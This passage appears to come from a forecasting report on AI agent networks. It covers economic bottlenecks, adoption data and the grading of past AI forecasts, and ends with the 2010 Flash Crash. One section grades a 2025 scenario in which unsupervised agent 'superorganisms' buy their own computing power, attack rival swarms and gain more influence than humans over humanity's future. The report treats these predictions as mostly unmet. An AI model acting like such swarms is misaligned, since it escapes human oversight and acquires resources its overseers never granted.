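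Demirer and colleagues estimated that σ is about 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. With that value, the standard formula for total output is:

Y = [*s*X⁻³ + (1 − *s*)H⁻³]^(−1/3)

X is the amount of automated work and H the amount of human work, both equal to 1 at the start, and *s* is the automated work's initial share of costs. If *s* is one half and human work stays the same, doubling the automated work raises total output by 21%, and making it infinite raises output by only 26%.

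If AI does a share *s* of the work, even infinite automated work cannot raise output above (1 − *s*)^(−1/3) times its starting level. That limit is 1.26 if AI does half the work, 2.2 if it does 90% and 4.6 if it does 99%. The limit disappears only when AI can do all the work. Jones (2026) likewise concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

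Jones adds that weak links may make harm come sooner even as they delay benefits, because damaging one link can disable the whole chain. This is another reason to expect agent networks to cause serious failures before they bring large gains.

The calculation applies an estimate from software to the whole economy, where σ could be higher or lower. It also holds the organisation of work fixed, but that could change. For example, a restaurant with very fast cooks could start delivering meals and would then need fewer tables.

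### Reorganising firms

Protocols such as MCP may lower the connection costs that determine the timing in the patchwork account. Even then, a firm still has to decide which jobs to give the agents, who is responsible for mistakes, and what its employees should do instead.

Reorganisation of this kind causes the initial dip in the productivity J-curve, a pattern that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described. Measured productivity falls and then rises, forming a J on a graph. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a day, and ten of them spend a year redesigning its work around agents. Measured output falls to 90 units a day for the same hours, and the statistics leave out the value of the redesign. If the firm then produces 115 units a day with all 100 employees back at work, measured productivity rises 28% from its low point, but the firm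 is only 15% more productive than it was at the start.

Weak productivity figures are therefore compatible with large gains later. But forecasters can use the J-curve to explain away almost any disappointing figure, so they need separate evidence that firms are reorganising.

There is little such evidence so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% in total over the next three. In US Census Bureau data from last winter, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure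 of AI Diffusion*. Most of these firms do not seem to have started a costly redesign. If the J-curve applies to them, their productivity has yet to dip, and the large gains would come only after that.

### Physical work, law and trust

AI use is lowest where work is physical. Farming, transport and construction lag far behind information, finance and professional services, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which uses national Census data. Agents can plan a building, but they can't pour the concrete without robots, which have to be manufactured first.

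Physical steps also limit how much time agents can save. Suppose a new battery takes three years to design and seven more to test and put into mass production. If agents design it in a day, the total only falls from ten years to about seven. Agents could also improve the testing and the factory, but aging materials and building machinery would still take time.

Legal requirements and a lack of trust could also slow the spread, but how much delay they will cause is largely guesswork. In many places, a licensed engineer must approve structural designs, and some drugs require a doctor's prescription. If an agent hires another company's agent and the work goes wrong, a court may have to decide who pays. Firms may avoid such deals until insurers and judges have dealt with a few such disputes. These barriers could fall quickly, because a government can change a licensing rule in months, and a firm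 may become more willing to trust agents once its competitors profit from them.

### What the economic data show

The share of US businesses using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which draws on the same survey, shows a rise from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026. At that pace, half of businesses would use AI around the end of 2029. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the Bureau broadened its question that month from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function.

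Other measures are higher. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) analyses Census data showing that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September, based on data from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers may not be typical. The overall Census figure is lower partly because it counts a two-person shop and a large bank equally. None of these measures distinguishes a team of agents from an employee asking a chatbot to improve an email.

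Productivity growth looks healthy but not extraordinary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that US output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Growth over the full year was 2.4%, close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Quarterly figures are unreliable, and the Bureau first estimated this one at 3.6%. Transformation by the measure used here would require at least 8% a year for two consecutive years.

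It is also unclear how much of the recent productivity growth comes from AI. Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effect on national productivity appeared small so far, and that the improvement probably had causes that predate generative AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, examines total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. Adjusted for how hard firms were working their staff and equipment, it rose by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5%.

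So far, AI has affected the economy more through the building of data centres than through its use. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the US economy with and without the surge in data-centre investment. By the third quarter of 2026, investment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that was imported equipment. The surge therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the spending that followed from rising AI share prices.

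Furman left out productivity gains from using AI, and called the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". His estimate also covers only the United States, while imported chips count towards output in the countries that make them. But even worldwide, investment alone could not transform the economy. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total AI investment at nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Doubling it in a year would directly add only about one percentage point to world growth.

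### Could AI companies bypass the rest of the economy?

Most of these obstacles arise when AI companies sell to everybody else. An AI company that uses agents for its own research avoids many of them. It already has the chips and expertise, its experiments produce results that a computer can score, and it rarely needs a customer's trust or a regulator's approval.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), like *AI 2027*, examines a loop in which AI improves the AI that does the research. Seven million digital workers would be a small workforce for the world economy, but Epoch AI roughly estimates that the leading AI companies together have only about 10,000 employees. If most of the digital workers did AI research, they could speed it up enormously.

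The loop also needs money, but that doesn't require the whole economy to adopt AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models a cycle in which better AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more computing power. "Output" in the model can mean either national GDP or one company's revenue, so AI capability may accelerate without a noticeable effect on the economy. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, with especially strong demand for coding and agents. Revenue from a few industries that adopt AI early may be enough to finance the research.

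The AI that emerged might spread much faster than today's. Firms must redesign their work around current agents because those agents have odd gaps in their abilities. An agent that could learn a job like a new employee would require less redesign. It could also check its own work more reliably and help design the robots and factories that physical work requires. On this view, slow adoption in 2026 is weak evidence about how fast AI would spread after a breakthrough in 2028. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies a substantial speed-up from AI while national productivity still looks ordinary, which is some evidence that the loop has begun.

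However, AI research has weak links too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists computing power for experiments, the supply of data and the length of training runs as constraints. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for results.

AI companies will eventually depend on the wider economy to keep adding computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Continuing at the same pace after that would require total AI investment to more than double every year from around $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI is already speeding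 up economic growth dramatically.

That limit probably lies beyond 2029, so it does not rule out a bypass before then. A bypass could bring much more capable AI within a few years even if most firms had barely changed. But it would not by itself lead to 10% growth in world output, because somebody would still have to use that AI to produce more goods and services.

### Models with and without an explosion

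Economists have modelled both accelerating and slowing progress in automated AI research. In a simple model, AI doubles in efficiency in twelve months, which also doubles the automated research workforce. If each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each takes three times as much research as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. An explosion therefore requires research to get harder more slowly than the workforce grows. Models of this kind often omit bottlenecks in the rest of the economy.

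In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) emphasise bottlenecks. Their model divides production into tasks and fits them to US history. At the task level, machine productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than human productivity, so automation moves work from people to faster-improving machines. But as the tasks that improve quickly become cheap and plentiful, those that improve slowly limit total output. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their results that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

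Jones and Tonetti's results depend heavily on how quickly AI improves at the slow tasks. In their fastest scenario, called "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the rapid progress of computer chips, economic growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, predicting that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

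The disagreement is mainly about how soon AI will be able to do the last essential tasks to be automated. If those tasks still require people or physical work for decades, even excellent agents will have a limited effect on output. If AI takes them over within a few years, growth could become very fast, even in a model with weak links. Agents' progress in mathematics and code does not settle this, because those were never likely to be the last tasks automated.

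Even the faster forecast does not imply a transformation by the end of 2029. If the growth rate rose by the same proportion every year, from 3% in 2026 to 30% in 2040, it would pass 10% in about 2033.

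## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

Researchers, company leaders and professional forecasters have made predictions about AI for specific dates for about a decade, and many of those dates have passed. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI models would improve, especially at mathematics. They were more accurate about the wider economy, where few expected large changes by now. Forecasts with specific dates are much rarer for networks of agents, and a detailed one from April 2025 predicted much faster change than has occurred.

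### Brier scores and calibration

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.1² = 0.01. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

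A single score of 0.81 is weak evidence against a forecaster, because well-calibrated forecasters sometimes get one too. Forecasters are well calibrated if about a tenth of the events they put at 10% happen, about half of those they put at 50%, and so on. If one of ten events they put at 10% happens, their average score is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01)/10 = 0.09, which is very good.

Groups of forecasters are often well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The predicted probabilities generally matched how often events happened, although forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

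Calibration is harder to judge for AI forecasts because the questions are closely connected. If models improve faster than expected, forecasts about twenty different benchmarks can all be wrong in the same direction. Those twenty errors mostly reflect a single mistake about the pace of progress.

### What AI researchers expected

In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their estimates "just right" overall after comparing them with events up to 2023.

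The researchers' longer-range forecasts have been less stable. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that this date was 13 years earlier than the one in the previous year's survey.

The wording of the question mattered even more. When the 2023 survey asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

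### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a large tournament in 2022. The 169 participants were experts in the subjects concerned and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The institute has since graded 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

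| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, both far worse than a forecast of 50% would have scored. Across the four outcomes, the superforecasters' average probability was 9.7% and the experts' was 24.6%. If these are the probabilities they gave to AI doing at least as well as it did, calibrated forecasters should average about 50% over many questions, because results would fall in the upper half of their predicted range as often as the lower half. But these averages cover only four questions,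 all about the same few years of progress.

Over all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters still failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule. The choice of questions gave the simple rules some advantage, because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

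### The panel that followed

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public regularly since June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists and staff of AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared many of the panel's forecasts with events up to October 2026. Todd writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025. The table combines his figures with figures from Murphy and colleagues and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

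| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (problems that could take a PhD student days) | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

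The largest miss is on FrontierMath, where only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more even by 2030. The software forecast went out of date fastest. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest such task took a skilled person an hour and a half. Before the survey closed on 11 May, METR published the new figure of about three hours.

Forecasts made one year ahead have been more accurate than those made several years ahead, which mostly underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that, in a survey of predictions about the end of 2025, the median forecasts were close to the outcome on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. Forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by about 20 percentage points. They overestimated the score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified,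 according to Lifland and Kokotajlo, predicting 88% when the best model reached 81%.

The panel has revised its views modestly upward. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI's most likely impact by 2040 was that of a "technology of the century", like electricity, rose from 38% to 53% in the nine months to spring 2026. The headline date for AGI, 2050, makes the experts sound more confident than they are, because it is the median date assuming most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, which implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and about 20% by 2039.

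The panel's experts estimated what percentage of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario for AI progress in 2030, the one closest to what AI company leaders predict. The average answer was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues report as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But an expert who was certain that 23% of colleagues would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that all of them would.

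### Mathematics

Several groups had estimated when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, so these problems are a convenient test of forecasts. OpenAI's agents solved one on 5 September 2026 with their proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

In two surveys, one in 2023 and another of more than 1,000 people in December 2024, AI researchers answered a question about AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Only 17 people had contributed to *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) on the forecasting website Metaculus. Traders on a play-money prediction market bet on *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030*. LEAP's expert panel answered in 2025, in its second wave of questions.

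| Forecaster | Made in | When AI would solve a Millennium problem |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | In 27 years, or about 2050 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | About 2054 |
| Metaculus | October 2024 or later | 26.5% before 2030, median December 2035 |
| Prediction market | July 2025 | 31% before 2030 |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |

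The panel's 10% for 2027 has a Brier score of 0.81, and Todd's 7% scores 0.86. For the period to 2030, the market's 31% scores 0.48 and the panel's 20% scores 0.64. The researchers gave no probabilities for 2026, so they have no Brier score, but their dates were the furthest off. Those who answered in December 2024 expected a wait of 29 years, but it took 21 months. In November, a mathematician working with Claude solved a second Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis.

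The panel's experts also disagreed widely. A quarter gave at least an 81% chance of a solution by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. The higher forecasts now look much better, although they do not show that those experts expected anything in 2026.

A few people were close. LEAP cites a January 2025 remark from Google DeepMind that a solution was a year to a year and a half away. It took 20 months, and a different company produced it. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted such a result in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

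How a forecast resolves can depend heavily on the question's criteria. The Metaculus question requires an AI system "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Because OpenAI's staff steered the search, people could dispute whether the system operated independently. The same event clearly satisfies the panel's question, which only requires that AI solved or substantially assisted in solving a problem.

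Todd gives some reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas.

Another mistake was to extend benchmark scores in a straight line. Todd now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it reaches 64% after two and a half years. A straight-line forecast based on the first doubling would add two points every six months and would have given 12%. The doubling has to stop before the score reaches 100%, but the straight-line forecast is far too low by then.

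### How *AI 2027* has fared

The scenario *AI 2027*, in which copies of one company's model automate AI research, contains many numerical predictions for specific dates. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025. They calculated a pace for each one, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means progress was half as fast as predicted, and found an overall pace of about 65%.

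The scenario's individual predictions varied greatly in accuracy. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025 instead of June.

By August 2026 the estimate had risen to 70–90%, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Actual progress had probably caught up somewhat with the forecast, but the estimates are not strictly comparable, because the group had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress had been slowest. Their biggest error was predicting that the public would care more about AI, since the survey they had chosen to track this showed no increase. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects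 into one national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened.

Revenue, meanwhile, was well ahead of the scenario, in which the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. In November, METR's estimate of the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic was also ahead of the scenario.

A pace somewhat below 1 should not count heavily against the authors, because their median dates for AGI were later than 2027. It matters more that they graded their own predictions. An outsider's *AI 2027 Tracker* reached a broadly similar result in April 2026, with 27 of 53 predictions confirmed, ahead or on track, four behind, and 22 still emerging or not yet testable. The success rate is 51% counting those 22 and 87% excluding them.

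The most important predictions in *AI 2027* are still unresolved. Up to 2026, it mostly describes better models, more revenue and more computing power. It predicts the leap from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, and the accuracy of its earlier predictions is only modest evidence for that one.

### A scenario about networks, graded

In April 2025, the same month *AI 2027* came out, Aaron Vanzyl published a two-year scenario in which networks of agents drive the change. Vanzyl compared the models of the time to single-celled organisms, describing the models as capable but not individually a threat to the world. In the scenario, groups of these models take the leading role in directing humanity's future before any single agent can outperform people.

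| Part of the scenario | Expected | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People build and supervise "AI corporations" of agents | April–July 2025 | Partly met, about a year late |
| Largely unsupervised "superorganisms" overtake them | August 2025–early 2026 | Not met |
| Superorganisms with different owners trade with and attack one another | Early 2026–early 2027 | Not met so far |
| AI has more influence than people on humanity's future | Early 2027 | Not gradable |

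Vanzyl used "AI corporation" to mean a team of dozens to hundreds of agents organized like a human firm, with managers and employees. People would watch it closely and fix its mistakes. Vanzyl thought this required no new technology and expected that by May 2025 one person would be able to build apps, films and businesses in weeks.

Agents became useful in 2025, but mostly not in this form. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that personal-assistant agents struggled to find widespread use that year, while coding agents did far better. Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September, but a programmer directing a coding agent is not running a company of them. Supervised teams of dozens of agents were doing impressive work by the summer of 2026, including the first formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem. The grade is only "partly met" because these teams came late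 and businesses built in weeks remain hard to find. Although developers are launching more apps, use of new apps has not increased.

A superorganism, by contrast, would be a swarm of potentially millions of agents that organises itself to maximise a reward chosen by people. Vanzyl expected 99.9% of these swarms to fail, but predicted that one or two would outperform the corporations by luck and that everybody would then copy them. Some swarms would buy their own computing power.

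By early 2026, there was no publicly known self-organising swarm of AI agents that outcompeted designed ones. Moltbook had appeared by then with a very large number of agents, but they shared no goal, and people steered many of them. Anthropic's later team of 1,000 agents is closer to such a swarm in size and independence, but people designed its organisation in advance. Large teams with little supervision have therefore arrived, but self-organising swarms that outcompete designed ones have not.

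Vanzyl also expected cautious companies to avoid such large groups and named Anthropic as an example. Anthropic's 1,000-agent run contradicts that.

Vanzyl expected that in the third phase, a superorganism building an app would hand the design work to another company's superorganism, and their owners would know little about the deal. A few products let one company's agent delegate work to another's, and agents make some small payments. These are only early steps, and the phase is due to end within weeks or months. Vanzyl also expected rival swarms to fight over chips and energy, but there is no good evidence that they have.

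Vanzyl predicted in this phase that "sheltered" models, kept off the open internet, would fall behind those that learned from interacting with other AI there. Instead, sheltered agents produced some of the strongest results of 2026, including OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and Anthropic's second Fermat proof.

The last phase begins when the "collective effective intelligence" of all AI exceeds that of humans. It cannot be graded, even in 2027, because no clear sign or benchmark would mark that moment, as Vanzyl acknowledged.

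Readers raised both problems at the time. One thought August 2025 was too early for superorganisms, since *AI 2027* placed something similar in 2027, after agents had learned to work alone for the equivalent of months. The same reader asked for numbers describing a superorganism. Another comment called collective effective intelligence a useless metric because nobody could measure it, plot it and extend the line. It suggested saying instead that AI has more influence than humans on humanity's future. That is clearer, but nobody knows how to measure it either.

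Vanzyl deserves credit for giving dates and inviting people to dispute them. Vanzyl wrote the scenario in definite language for readability, but listed the main doubts, which were that superorganisms might never beat supervised teams and that secret laboratories might stay ahead. Both doubts have proved justified so far. The scenario has no Brier score because Vanzyl attached no probabilities. A chain of four phases is unlikely to happen in full. If each phase has a 60% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all four is 13%.

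Which of the scenario's predictions came true is more informative than its failure as a whole. Vanzyl was right that developers would build larger teams of agents and supervise them less. The predictions about self-organisation and trade between networks, which distinguish the scenario from a forecast of better models, have been the least accurate.

### Are technical forecasts too slow and economic ones too fast?

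One common summary of this record is that technical milestones arrive earlier than people expect and economic effects later. It is partly right.

The technical half holds up well for mathematics and for forecasts several years ahead, with exceptions such as SWE-bench Verified in 2025. Whether the economic half holds up depends on whose forecasts one grades. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have not been any. AI companies' revenue and the use of AI at work have even grown faster than forecasters expected.

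It was mainly prominent individuals who expected too much too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions, of which five had come due by September. Four had failed:

- Radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.
- AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

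Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the forecast about agents, the closest of the four to the subject of networks. Todd thinks company leaders have recently been only a little too optimistic. Anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

It is more useful to sort forecasts by how many other people have to act for them to come true than by whether they are "technical" or "economic". A company can raise a benchmark score by itself. Selling subscriptions requires customers, but each can sign up in minutes. Replacing radiologists requires hospitals, regulators, insurers and patients to change what they do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares capabilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because some uses have to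 be approved city by city.

The 2022 tournament's forecasts outside AI support this view. The same forecasters who underestimated progress on AI benchmarks were much too optimistic about climate technologies that require building industrial plants. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

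### How selection distorts the record

The measured accuracy of AI forecasts depends on which forecasts are counted. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions. Extreme claims attract attention and usually fail, so its hit rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The annual State of AI Report avoids this problem by grading every prediction it makes for the following year. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. The 48% success rate is hard to interpret without probabilities, because it would be excellent if the predictions were long shots but poor if they were near-certainties.

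People now quote Schmidt's forecast because it came true, which biases the record in the opposite direction. With thousands of people publicly predicting AI's future, somebody was bound to be right about mathematics, and one success does not show that the same person will be right about the economy.

Forecasts that are still open cause a subtler distortion. A prediction that something will happen by 2030 can come true early, but it cannot fail until 2030. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 100 events a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and five of them have happened by the end of 2026. Grading only those five gives an average Brier score of 0.64, where lower is better. By 2030, 20 events will have happened and 80 will not, and the average will be 0.16.

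Some of the evidence for underestimation has this flaw, because the panel's forecasts for FrontierMath and the Millennium problems were overtaken early, while those that might prove too high remain open. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, and driverless cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips. Both forecasts could still prove too high. But the tournament's benchmark questions and the panel's questions about the end of 2025 had fixed dates that have passed, and their results also show underestimation. Forecasters did underestimate AI progress, though probably by less than a list of early surprises suggests.

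Vague forecasts rarely count as failures. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that one passage they graded as correct was already true when they published it. The claim by Evans and colleagues that the intelligence explosion is "already here" can't be proved wrong. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, Redwood Research had to write its own definition of "powerful AI" before it could assess Anthropic's prediction that such AI might arrive by early 2027. It then gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. Without a definition agreed beforehand, both sides could claim next spring to have been right.

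### From benchmarks to networks

Almost all of this record concerns single models, or results that do not depend on how many agents took part. Even if forecasters have underestimated AI in general, it follows only for some claims that they are also underestimating agent networks.

The tendency to underestimate AI progress applies best to what agent teams can achieve in total. A better model improves every member of a team, so people who expected models to improve slowly also expected weak teams. The number of agents has also exceeded forecasts. OpenAI was running 10,000 agents in September 2026, whereas in the timeline that Kumar wrongly attributed to Google DeepMind, networks passed 1,000 agents only in 2030. But that timeline also linked networks of that size to possible emergent AGI, and there is no clear evidence of that so far.

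We can learn much less from the record about whether communication adds something that separate agents lack. That depends on the gap between a team's score and the score of separate agents, and a better model raises both. Suppose a team solves 30% of a set of tasks and separate agents solve 5%. If the next model raises those scores to 80% and 60%, a forecaster who expected slow progress was badly wrong about both. Yet the result no longer meets the standard of tasks that a team can solve and separate agents almost never can. None of the benchmark forecasts above was about such a gap.

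Open networks depend on many independent owners trusting one another, agreeing on terms and continuing to take part. In this they resemble hospitals and hydrogen plants more than benchmarks, so the forecasting record gives reason to expect delays. Vanzyl's third phase is a small example of such a delay, but it is only one scenario, and x402 payments and A2A are too new for a slow start to be strong evidence.

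Trend lines are also less useful for forecasting networks of agents. In the tournament, extending the current trend worked better than most people's judgement, and it would have helped many forecasters of AI benchmarks too. Nobody has comparable data over time on the benefits of interaction between agents. If those benefits appear only after a coordination threshold, as Puelma Touzel's theory allows, the trend would look flat beforehand, and extending it would not predict them.

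Identifying the most accurate forecasters also doesn't show which long-range views to adopt. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. The tournament's next large group of questions comes due in 2030. It includes a question about the share of people in the labour force across OECD countries, which will test expectations about the economy far more directly than another mathematics benchmark would.

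## How often have comparable changes occurred, and what probability does that suggest?

Interacting trading programs have caused several sudden disruptions since 2010. New technologies have transformed the economy over decades, but nothing on record has transformed it within a few years. Forecasters can still use past cases to estimate a base rate, or how often events of a given kind have happened. The base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases they compare with the present one.

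The table lists four reference classes. The percentages are illustrations of what each count would imply, and they concern very different events.

| Kind of event | Cases | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|---|
| Large, brief market crash or surge | Four from 2010 to 2016 | 75% for another within three years |
| Jump worth a century of past progress | Ten events in 38 trends, 2650 BC to 1987 | 0.3% for one trend within three years |
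| General-purpose technology that transforms the economy within a decade | None of 14 since the late 18th century | 6% for the next such technology |
| New phase of world economic growth | Two in about 10,000 years | 0.06% to 1.6% within three years |

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash is the best-documented case of programs with different owners producing a sudden effect together. Staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed it in findings released on 30 September 2010, part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

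At 2:32 p.m., on a day when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures that follow the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They avoid holding large positions, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts. Their heavy trading during those minutes also raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. With few other buyers, the high-frequency traders began passing contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. By then the E-Mini had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes.

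At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the E-Mini began to recover, but the disruption had spread to individual shares, where many firms had paused their own systems. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments before. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00.

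The 9% rule shows how this kind of feedback can sustain itself. Suppose each contract the program sells leads others to trade *k* contracts in the next minute. The program then sells another 0.09*k* contracts, so each sale leads to more than one further sale once *k* exceeds about 11. Ordinary investors who buy and hold would not generate that much trading, but high-frequency traders passing contracts to one another could. The models of coordination have the same kind of threshold, at a gain of one.

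No single group of traders explains the crash. *The Flash Crash*, a study of trading records from that week, found that high-frequency traders did not cause it, although 15 of them had accounted for 34% of E-Mini volume in the three days before it. The same fund had sold as many contracts before without a crash. That time it traded partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

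### How often do trading programs fail together?

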